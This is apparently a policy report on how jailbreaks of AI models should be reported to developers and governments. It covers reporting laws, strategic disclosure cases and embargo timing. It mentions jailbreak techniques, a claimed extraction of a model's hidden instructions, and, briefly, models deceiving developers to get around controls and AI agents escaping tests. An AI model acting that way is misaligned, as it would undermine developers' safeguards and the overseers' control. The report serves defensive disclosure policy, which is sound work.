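CISA's weakness matters most for protecting likely victims. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force, and that experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Even if CAISI confirmed within a day that a jailbreak threatens power companies, there might be nobody with the staff and contacts to call them all.

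Ministers should be told early in two situations: when attackers are already using a dangerous jailbreak, because a shutdown may then be justified, and when a technical body has confirmed the danger but the developer won't act. In either case, the minister should get the testers' findings along with the warning.

### Does the law require a report?

Four recent laws set deadlines for reporting AI or software problems to a government. None requires an outsider who finds a problem to report it, and most of the duties they place on developers don't cover a jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

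| Law | Applies from | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Jailbreak with no known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Not reportable |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not reportable |
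| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Not a serious incident, but may require an updated risk report |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, with a fuller notice by 72 hours | Not reportable |

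California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm: stolen or altered model files that lead to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that comes true, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth requires no harm, but it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, not a user deceiving the model, as in a jailbreak. The state must also accept incident reports from the public, under the same definition.

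New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, counted a "critical failure" of a model's technical controls as an incident if it showed an increased risk of severe harm. A universal jailbreak that got a model to help with weapons could well have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

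The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Its voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines that depend on the harm, including two days for infrastructure disruption and ten for a death. Companies that sign the code also give the AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could be such a reason, and the AI Office would then learn of it through the update, though not within a day.

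The Cyber Resilience Act looks the most promising, because it covers flaws and requires a first report within 24 hours. But this duty applies only once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The Act also mostly excludes services that run entirely on a company's own servers, so it would usually not cover a chatbot on a website but might cover a coding assistant that people install. Even for a covered product, it is unclear whether a jailbreak that harms outsiders counts as a vulnerability. Anyone can report a flaw voluntarily under the Act.

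At the federal level, the US relies on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the non-binding accord. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) names only one of these goals, which is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

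A separate federal framework for testing new models might include more detail, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised it in August and hasn't released it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) adds that even the companies consulted were largely relying on memory of its contents. Developers therefore can't be sure they are following any reporting rule it contains.

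New legislation could fill the gap. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a bill in July that would have the government track AI security and safety incidents and create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with some members chosen by the heads of CISA, the NSA and the Treasury. But the government could track incidents without requiring companies to report jailbreaks, and whether a jailbreak counted would depend on the definition of an incident.

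Defining a reportable jailbreak could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another federal proposal, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A jailbreak rule could avoid some of this delay by using a test that a developer can apply on the day it learns of a jailbreak, such as whether the technique is universal in a named field and still works.

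### Gold Eagle takes software flaws

The June order also directed the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteer to take part. The administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and it sounds like the right place for a jailbreak report.

Gold Eagle is meant to handle ordinary software flaws in very large numbers, because AI models now find so many. It checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC runs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Government and industry engineers also decide which flaws to fix first and help distribute the patches.

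CISA describes Gold Eagle's input as "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", which means reports that AI helped to produce, not reports about weaknesses in AI. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. So if someone jailbreaks a model and it finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, only the flaw belongs in Gold Eagle. The finder would have to report the jailbreak technique separately, and the order doesn't make anyone responsible for connecting the two reports.

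A finder could still send a jailbreak to CERT/CC through VINCE, as people did in 2025, but reports might sit for weeks or months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Moussouris told the publication that CERT/CC doesn't have the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of Gold Eagle's size.

Expanding Gold Eagle to cover jailbreaks would bring other problems. Like any central store of unfixed flaws, it would attract attackers. The clearinghouse had already begun collecting flaws when officials told The Record (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*) that they were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. Experts also doubt that the Treasury should lead, since researchers and vendors have spent decades learning to trust CERT/CC and CISA.

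*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, found that the launch announcement didn't explain how long findings would stay among the participants or whether a participant could warn its own customers. Legal protection was also uncertain. Gold Eagle depends on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats. In September, another firm, Wiley Rein, warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the law would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it. Even if it were renewed, it isn't clear that the law would protect a company sharing a jailbreak.

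Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects that every flaw will eventually come with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", but no US government office has published one for jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's promise and the CNAS process

When the government lifted the export controls on 30 June, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will share the safeguards it builds in response so officials can test them independently, show the government its reports on attackers before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse. A new team monitors the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic will start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

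Sharing the new safeguard is the most useful of these promises, because it lets officials test the safeguard themselves instead of relying only on the company's word. The promise to notify is vaguer. Anthropic says it will act "quickly" but doesn't say within how many hours, which office it will tell, or how severe a jailbreak must be to count as significant. It could fix all three problems by tying its draft severity scale to a timetable, for example by promising to notify CAISI within 24 hours of confirming a jailbreak in the top band. For now, the company alone decides when it has to notify, and the promise binds no other developer.

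CNAS designed the government's side of the exchange four days earlier. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process that would:

- take in new reports
- reproduce each attack and its variants
- test the attack on models from across the industry
- judge its severity
- share the results within the government
- authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk

The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were gaining ground. The government would then choose a response to match the severity. The mildest would be to have the developer patch the jailbreak. Stronger responses would be to correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users who have proved their identity, or, as the strongest, cut off public access.

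This would have helped in June, because officials would have tested the "fix this code" prompt on other models before any decision to restrict Fable 5. The middle options would also have given the two sides more to discuss than whether the model should be on or off.

The CNAS proposal sets no deadlines, so a jailbreak could wait in a queue while it still worked. Giving agencies the authority to approve publication could turn a short embargo into a permanent one, and it is hard to see how they would enforce it on a finder abroad. Having the NSA receive reports may also scare off researchers. CAISI could receive them instead and ask the NSA for help when a case needed it.

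O'Brien and colleagues would have a single coordinator, chosen by Congress, receive reports, and a named agency lead the defenders for each type of risk. They also want a shared guide for deciding what to do about a report, rather than only scoring it. Much of the reporting system they hoped to improve no longer exists, because it rested on a 2023 executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Their division of labour is still sound, because an official who receives a report about a virus-design tool should already know which health agency to call.

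### What a state may do with a secret

Governments have long used some of the software flaws they learn about. In the US, agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for spying, law enforcement or military operations. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An interagency board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could provide. The NSA runs the secretariat. The rules favour disclosure, but individual decisions are secret.

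Keeping a flaw secret proved dangerous earlier in 2017. The NSA had reportedly used a weakness in Windows for more than five years before somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March, and thieves published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. They generally can't publish the flaw before a fix exists, and nobody may share details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced how these reports reach bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence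 service.

An early case showed that the ministry took the rules seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, the logging flaw, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the software, as most security researchers would recommend. A month later, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company hadn't promptly told it about the flaw.

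A jailbreak is usually less useful to a spy agency than a flaw like Log4Shell. It works only on the developer's servers, where staff can see and block it, and it doesn't by itself open anyone else's computer. Prompt injection is an exception, because an agency could use it against people whose AI assistants read messages the agency sends. American agencies have little need to jailbreak American models, since the June order provides for developers to give them access before release. A jailbreak is much more useful to a government that can't get such access.

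These precedents support telling the developer before any government, or at least on the same day. An agency gains little by keeping a technique secret when the developer is already blocking it. The precedents also raise the question of whether the American process covers jailbreaks. Its rules were written for flaws in computer products, so officials could decide that a jailbreak isn't covered and keep it secret without any review. CAISI could remove that doubt by publicly promising to send every jailbreak it receives to the affected developer within a fixed time. Moussouris, in *Insights*, similarly calls for government evaluators, like the laboratories, to be able to warn the people affected when AI agents escape their tests.

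### Which countries should hear?

The government of the developer's home country has the best claim to an early report, because it has the most power over the company and often has a testing agreement with it. For Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, that is the US government. A finder in another country may reasonably prefer to report first to a body at home. For example, a British researcher could report a jailbreak of an American model to UK AISI, which already has contacts at the main companies and can approach CAISI, its US counterpart.

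Governments of other countries where there are likely to be victims should also be warned, but they don't need the jailbreak prompt. For example, if a jailbreak helps people attack a type of control system that German and Japanese factories use, both governments need to know about the new danger. The developer is usually better placed than the finder to send these warnings, because it knows where its customers are and can check its logs for signs of use against a particular country.

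A multinational developer could share the jailbreak technique with only one or two testing bodies and send everyone else the same short notice on the same day. Telling only the US government would be simpler, but other governments would learn of the jailbreak from the press, as the US government did with Meltdown and Spectre. European officials might also ask why a company that reports to them by law had told its home government weeks earlier. The notice should go first to countries with a technical office that can receive it in confidence.

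China is the hardest case. A jailbreak reported to DeepSeek may reach the Chinese government two days later, if the authorities treat a jailbreak as a product flaw. That is tolerable for a minor jailbreak, but it is another reason to send DeepSeek a dangerous one only after the other hosted models have a fix. A researcher inside China has fewer choices, because the 2021 rules appear to allow reporting directly to Anthropic or OpenAI about their own products, but not to CERT/CC or UK AISI.

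## How can disclosure be used for strategic ends?

People who report a dangerous flaw often have something to gain. Strategic disclosure means choosing a report's recipient, timing or framing for private advantage. For example, a company might report a jailbreak of a competitor's model to a regulator during a product launch, or a finder might bet against the developer's shares before publishing a jailbreak. A strategic report can still be true and worth acting on.

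### What each party can gain

A rival gains if a government restricts the developer's product, because customers then need a substitute. The rival only has to convince an official with the power to act, not the public. An investor who owns part of the developer usually wants a jailbreak kept quiet, while one who has bet against the company wants people to worry about it.

Finders may want money, attention or a faster fix. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted what he described as the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Posting a jailbreak publicly gets immediate attention, but some people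 do it because they believe openness makes models safer, so a public post doesn't prove that the finder wanted attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add retaliation as a motive. They cite a researcher who had recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or break promises.

A developer can gain by hiding a report, calling it minor, or saying nothing until a fix is ready so that news coverage focuses on the repair. An official can use a report as grounds to act against a company the government already dislikes. If the official cites national security, outsiders may never see the evidence.

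### St. Jude Medical and the short seller

In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. St. Jude had an email address for such reports, but MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and buys them back later, making a profit if the price has fallen. Arghire reports that Muddy Waters licensed the research, hired MedSec as a consultant, and based MedSec's pay on the profits from the investment.

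The two firms published their report on 25 August and disclosed that they would profit if the shares fell. They saw a strong possibility that St. Jude would lose nearly half its revenue for about two years while it recalled and repaired the devices. The shares fell by as much as 10% that day (Fortune, 2016). University of Michigan researchers soon reviewed the report and concluded that its evidence was flawed and didn't prove the vulnerabilities existed. In September St. Jude sued both firms. At the time, St. Jude had agreed to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion (Fortune, 2016), so bad news could have been especially costly.

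But the devices did have serious flaws. In January 2017 the US government confirmed a flaw in the transmitter that sends data from a patient's implant to the doctor. The transmitter and St. Jude's website didn't verify each other's identity, so an attacker could get between them. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) rates its severity 8.9 out of 10 and credits MedSec with finding it. That August the government confirmed more of MedSec's findings, in the pacemakers. A nearby attacker could send commands to a pacemaker, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017).

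The financial prediction was less accurate. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reported no recall or halt in sales over the flaws, and no known attacks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advised patients to keep using the transmitters. Abbott had completed its purchase of St. Jude the week before.

MedSec's best defence is that St. Jude had played down an earlier warning and might have done the same with a private report from MedSec. St. Jude had commissioned a security assessment in 2014, but didn't accurately reflect the findings in its own risk ratings. The ratings therefore made the risks look acceptable when the assessors thought several were poorly controlled, according to the FDA's warning letter *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017).

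Even so, MedSec could have reported the flaws to St. Jude and the government, set a deadline, and published when it passed. Instead, the public heard about the flaws 137 days before the fix was generally available. Public pressure may have sped up the fix, but it may also have encouraged shortcuts. The FDA criticised St. Jude for releasing the fix without following the company's own procedures, which required a full investigation of the cause. Kingsley notes in *Are St. Jude Medical's Devices Secure?* that an FDA official hoped others wouldn't copy MedSec and Muddy Waters. Abbott later settled its case against Muddy Waters, according to Medtech Insight's *St. Jude, Short-Seller Wrestle Over Alleged Security Vulnerabilities*.

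### One day's notice for AMD

On 12 March 2018, CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli security firm, told the chip maker AMD about 13 flaws in AMD's products. Less than 24 hours later, CTS Labs announced the flaws publicly, with video interviews and a website whose address it had registered at least three weeks earlier. It kept the technical details from the public but gave them to AMD and several large technology and security companies.

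About three hours after the announcement, the investment research firm Viceroy Research published a 25-page report on AMD. Viceroy believed the shares were worth "$0.00" and that AMD would have to file for bankruptcy, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018). Viceroy's founder told Motherboard that the firm had never hidden that it was shorting AMD. SearchSecurity reports that someone had leaked the CTS Labs research to Viceroy before publication.

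It is less clear whether CTS Labs profited. Its report included a disclaimer that the firm "may have" an economic interest in the companies it wrote about. In an interview, *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs* (Cutress, 2018), its executives refused to say even what type of client had requested the work. Cutress also found that the firm's chief financial officer was listed as president of a New York hedge fund. These facts give good reason for suspicion, but they don't show that CTS Labs bet against AMD or worked for Viceroy.

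CTS Labs had paid the security firm Trail of Bits, reportedly $16,000, to check the flaws, which were real, and the attack code worked. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) also found no immediate risk to most users, because an attacker would first need administrator access to the computer and then a lot of further development work. The firm had advised CTS Labs to disclose the flaws through a coordinator. Cutress (2018) reported in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* that AMD confirmed the flaws eight days after it was told and promised fixes within weeks.

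CTS Labs argued that vendors use the waiting period to prepare their publicity and play down the problem. It also expected AMD to take many months, perhaps a year, to fix the flaws, and thought customers should know about them in the meantime. The St. Jude case supports the worry that vendors play down flaws. But CTS Labs' executives conceded that they had based their estimate of AMD's repair time on conversations with people in the industry, and AMD's own estimate was much shorter. A 90-day deadline would also have allowed CTS Labs to warn customers without waiting a year.

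AMD's shares ended the day higher, so any bet on a quick fall failed. Still, the short notice gave AMD little chance to respond. Trail of Bits had needed four or five days to reproduce the flaws, even with working code and step-by-step instructions, so AMD could hardly have done it overnight.

A strategic jailbreak claim could be even harder to rebut. Responsible finders withhold the prompt and the harmful output because they are dangerous, and a dishonest finder can do the same to hide an unimpressive result. Investors would see the same vague announcement either way.

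The finders in both software cases were right about the flaws, but the investment firms overstated the financial consequences. A bet against a company's shares pays off only if investors expect serious consequences, so a firm making that bet gains most by exaggerating them. With a jailbreak, the claim that most needs checking is how much it adds to what an attacker can do.

### Did Amazon have a motive?

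In June 2026, Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, sold Anthropic's models through a cloud service, and built competing models. These interests are public, but nobody has published evidence that they influenced Amazon's decision to tell the government about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* suggests that Amazon's report to the government may have been a warning to a disloyal partner. In April, Amazon put another $25 billion towards Anthropic's infrastructure. Less than a month later, Anthropic reportedly committed to spending $200 billion on cloud services from Google, one of Amazon's main rivals, and agreed to rent a data centre from SpaceX. Amazon was also developing AI agents that find and patch software flaws, which Mythos does well.

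This is inference, and Gizmodo itself concedes that attacking a competitor would make little sense when Amazon had so much invested in Anthropic. The shutdown put the value of Amazon's stake at risk and stopped its cloud customers from using Fable 5. It also cut off Amazon's access to Mythos, which it had been among the first companies to receive.

Amazon may have had no strategic motive. It may have tested the model, perhaps at the government's request, told Anthropic what it found, and mentioned it to officials when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to be speaking to them. Jassy also expressed concern about every leading company's models, which would be an odd thing to do if he wanted to single out Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon stayed out of the later negotiations.

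Much of this account comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may want to make the company look good. Axios's sources say Amazon acted more deliberately, calling officials specifically to share its report. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, but they couldn't establish whether he expected export controls.

The innocent explanation fits the known facts better, mainly because Amazon had a lot to lose. The other companies that called officials are harder to judge because their names are not public. Some may have been direct competitors with no stake in Anthropic, and it is unclear whether officials asked them to call.

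### Was Anthropic playing the finding down?

Anthropic had a strong interest in calling the jailbreak minor. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares. A serious jailbreak would have cast doubt on the safeguards that made Fable 5 fit to sell, at a time when investors were deciding what the company was worth.

Anthropic's first public statement also made the finding look less serious than its later one did. On 12 June, it said the technique had identified a small number of simple, previously known vulnerabilities. It didn't mention that Fable 5 had also produced an exploit in one case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this when it brought the model back.

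An innocent explanation is also possible. Anthropic wrote the statement within hours of receiving the order and may not have finished studying the report. It may also have considered the exploit unimportant, since older models could write the same one. Anthropic also said that a specific competitor's model, GPT-5.5, could match the results, which made its claim easier to test. But Amazon's report is still private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

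### Did the administration have a grudge?

The administration's quarrels with Anthropic are well documented. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it. The Pentagon later wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given a US business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

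Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks, by then an outside adviser, denied any link between these disputes and the export controls. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme concern for national security. According to The Decoder, an Axios source suggested that the government's relationship with Anthropic mattered more than the security risk. But the source in Axios's own story on the shutdown complained only that Anthropic hadn't taken the release seriously enough.

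The case for a grudge therefore rests on the history and on how broad the order was. But relations had seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on the release of Mythos, and officials later approved wider access to it. The government also lifted the controls in under three weeks, though even a short shutdown can hurt a company.

Distrust is a more likely explanation than a plan to punish Anthropic. Officials who already found the company difficult may have been quick to believe the worst about the jailbreak and slow to accept Anthropic's reassurances. But suspicion that officials held a grudge does harm even if it is wrong. Nolan quotes a researcher at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

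### Safeguards against abuse

It is hard to prove why someone reported a jailbreak, so safeguards should work whatever the motive. Most of them cost little time.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Declared interests | An interested party passing as a neutral one | Minutes |
| Written evidence | A claim that grows or changes as people repeat it | Minutes if a report exists, otherwise hours |
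| Same-day notice to the developer | Action against a developer that doesn't know what the claim is | Almost none |
| Independent reproduction before action | Action on a false or exaggerated claim | Hours to days |
| Right of reply | A decision based on one side's account | Hours, if there is a time limit |
| Cryptographic hash | Backdating a finding or secretly changing it | Seconds |

A declaration of interests has to be specific. CTS Labs's statement that it "may have" an interest was nearly useless. A finder should list any paying clients, competing products, lawsuits, and investments in the developer or its rivals. Officials should also declare any open disputes with the developer. A declaration doesn't stop anyone from profiting, as MedSec and Muddy Waters showed, but it helps readers see where to expect exaggeration. It can also lead them to dismiss a true report, so the report's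 claims should still be tested.

Providing written evidence and same-day notice would have taken almost no effort in June 2026, because Amazon's report already existed. Each extra copy adds some risk of a leak, but the developer needs the technique anyway to fix the problem. Same-day notice also gives a developer time to prepare excuses, which is a reason to let the finder respond to them. Same-day notice is enough for a private report to a government but far too short before publication, as the AMD case showed.

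Independent reproduction is the most valuable safeguard, but also the slowest. A tester with the exact prompts might confirm a jailbreak of a hosted model in hours, but would need longer to compare the output with what other models can do. Ideally, neither the finder nor the developer would choose the tester. Paid reviewers can still be useful if the contract lets them disagree publicly. CTS Labs paid Trail of Bits, which told the public that most users faced no immediate risk. In an emergency, officials can impose a short restriction while the tests run.

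A right of reply does little for a developer that doesn't know the details, as Anthropic complained in June. A written exchange would let the developer answer a specific claim and the finder respond. It needs a fixed time limit, perhaps a few hours in an urgent case, so that nobody can use it to stall.

A cryptographic hash proves that a finding existed by a certain date without revealing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, or find a different file that produces it. A finder would use it like this:

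1. Write down the technique, the model version, the test results and the date.
2. Add a long random number to the file. Without it, someone could guess a short prompt such as "fix this code" and check whether its hash matched.
3. Calculate the hash and publish it, or send it to a coordinator that records when it arrived.
4. Later, show the file to a tester, who calculates the hash again and checks that it matches.

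If CTS Labs had published a hash of its research, investigators could have shown that the research existed before a particular trade. A hash of Amazon's report could show whether Anthropic and the government received the same version. Developers could also hash their first severity grade so that they couldn't secretly change it later.

A hash can't show that a finding is true, who made it, or when the finder first knew about it. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of ten different claims and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Finders should therefore register their hashes under their own names with a coordinator, which can see how many each person has filed.

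## How long should details stay private, and what should the public learn?

A finder who has warned the developer still has to decide when to tell everyone else, and how much. A fix usually stops only some attacks, so publishing the jailbreak prompt can do a lot of harm even after the fix. Announcing only that the jailbreak exists does much less harm.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. One unit of harm is the harm that a secret, unfixed jailbreak does in a day. A secret jailbreak can still do harm because the finder may not be the only person who knows the technique. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some people who discover a jailbreak hoard it so they can use it before AI companies close the loophole.

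| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Daily harm while the technique is secret | 1 |
| *b* | Daily harm once the technique is public | 20 |
| *F* | Day of the fix | 10 |
| *r* | Share of the harm that survives the fix | 0 (complete fix) or 0.1 (leaky fix) |
| *L* | Life of the technique, in days | 365 |
| *T* | Day of publication | 90 |

If the finder publishes on or after the day of the fix, the total harm is:

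*aF* + *ra*(*T* − *F*) + *rb*(*L* − *T*)

The three terms cover the days before the fix, the days between the fix and publication, and the rest of the technique's life. With a complete fix, the total is 10, and publication adds nothing. A leaky fix raises the total to 568 (10 + 8 + 550), nearly all of it from the period after publication. If the finder never publishes, the total with a leaky fix is only 45.5.

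Never publishing can also do harm, because a developer under no pressure may work more slowly. If the fix slips to day 120, the total harm from never publishing rises to 144.5. The finder therefore wants a deadline, but publishing the technique does far more harm than the delay it prevents. Even if the deadline brings the fix forward from day 120 to day 10, publishing the technique on day 90 does less harm than never publishing only if less than about 2% of the harm remains after the fix.

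Even a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts, like Anthropic's for Fable 5, may not meet that standard, because attackers can retry and vary a prompt.

Now suppose the finder publishes only the jailbreak's existence, the affected model and a rough severity. More attackers will look for the jailbreak, so assume the daily harm doubles from 1 to 2. If the developer releases the fix by day 10 because it expects the announcement, the total harm is 73.

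| What the finder does (leaky fix) | Day of the fix | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Never publishes | 10 | 45.5 |
| Never publishes | 120 | 144.5 |
| Publishes the existence on day 90 | 10 | 73 |
| Publishes the technique on day 90 | 10 | 568 |
| Publishes the existence on day 90 | 120 | 199 |
| Publishes the technique on day 90 | 120 | 1,180 |

The last two rows cover a developer that misses the deadline. Publishing the technique at that point gives attackers 30 days with a working prompt and no fix. The developer can work this out, and may doubt that a responsible finder would do it. A threat to publish only the fact that the jailbreak exists is more believable, because carrying it out would do less harm.

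This assumes that developers would hurry to fix a jailbreak to avoid an announcement, even one that leaves out the prompt. The evidence that deadlines work comes from software, where finders publish the details, so the pressure on an AI developer might be weaker. Weaker pressure could be enough. If the deadline only brought the fix forward from day 120 to day 80, the total would be 136, still slightly less than the total for silence.

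### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission is the benefit of research. Other people can use a published technique to build better defences, which could lower *r* for many models at once. If publishing the technique immediately cut the leak from 10% to 1%, the total would also be 73. Defences take time to build, so the benefit would arrive later, but it could last longer than a year.

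Daily harm also changes over time. It may jump when a prompt becomes public and fall as developers block the exact wording. A jailbreak that helps with biological weapons might cause no harm for months and then contribute to a catastrophe, so a daily average is a poor measure of its danger. The calculation covers only one developer and leaves out users who would switch to a safer model if they knew about the jailbreak.

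Finders usually give *L* less attention than it deserves. Once a technique offers no capability gain, because the hosted model has been withdrawn or a downloadable one gives the same help, publishing it does almost no harm. For cyber jailbreaks that may take about a year, if open-weight models stay as close behind as CAISI estimated. But releasing a new model doesn't make the technique obsolete if the developer keeps selling the old one.

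### Sixty days, or no date

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, Transluce generally tells the developer of a publicly available system about a flaw first, then publishes within 60 days. It allows longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If a flaw may transfer to other companies' models, Transluce may warn those companies and the hosts as well.

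The 60 days apply to what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities. These are reproducible flaws that almost everyone considers undesirable, that could soon give attackers meaningful help, and that have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks among them, though they fit the last condition badly. A developer can block a particular technique but may have no fix for the weakness behind it, so it could argue that the flaw doesn't qualify.

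Transluce treats most other problems, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation and hate speech, as behavioural flaws. It decides case by case whether to publish these and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy protects anyone. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, publishing the flaw helps them choose another product and gives an attacker almost nothing. In the calculation, *b* is no higher than *a*, so waiting has little benefit.

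The policy has several exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as instructions for biological weapons, especially when nobody can patch the model.
- It may keep some attack prompts from everyone, including the developer, to test later whether the fix covers the wider weakness.
- It may give no warning to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that retaliates against researchers.
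- A non-disclosure agreement can override the normal rules, though Transluce promises to follow their spirit as far as the contract allows.

Keeping some test prompts back is a good idea that other finders could copy, because a developer that has seen them all can block those prompts and little else. The exception for uncooperative developers is more troubling. Surprise publication may be fair punishment for a company that threatens researchers, but a dangerous jailbreak mostly harms people outside the company. Transluce should still withhold the technique in such cases.

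That matters more than the choice of 60 days over 90. With the leaky fix above, publishing the technique on day 60 gives a total of 625, compared with 568 on day 90. Withholding it altogether lowers the total by more than 500 units compared with publishing on either date.

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach to flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." The company usually publishes only when the vendor agrees. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to repair properly. Google and Anthropic also expected more AI-found bugs, and both announced shorter limits in November 2026.

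An open-ended policy gives vendors flexibility but removes the pressure of a deadline. OpenAI keeps some pressure by listing reasons it may publish without a vendor's consent, such as the vendor not acting with appropriate diligence. It may also report the problem to a coordinator or a government agency instead of the public. Reporting to one of them first would suit jailbreaks well, although this policy doesn't cover them.

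A finder could combine the two organisations' approaches by setting a fixed date for announcing that a jailbreak exists and deciding case by case whether and when to disclose the technique. Transluce's exceptions already allow it to do this.

### When should an embargo end early?

OpenAI's reasons for publishing a flaw early include credible evidence that attackers are exploiting it, and a vendor that OpenAI can't reach or that doesn't respond. These are good reasons to release some details of a jailbreak early, but seldom the prompt.

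If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the likely victims need to know what attackers can now do. A power company, for example, can watch for a new type of attack without seeing the prompt. But if the prompt is circulating widely, secrecy mostly keeps it from defenders, so other developers and researchers should get it the same day.

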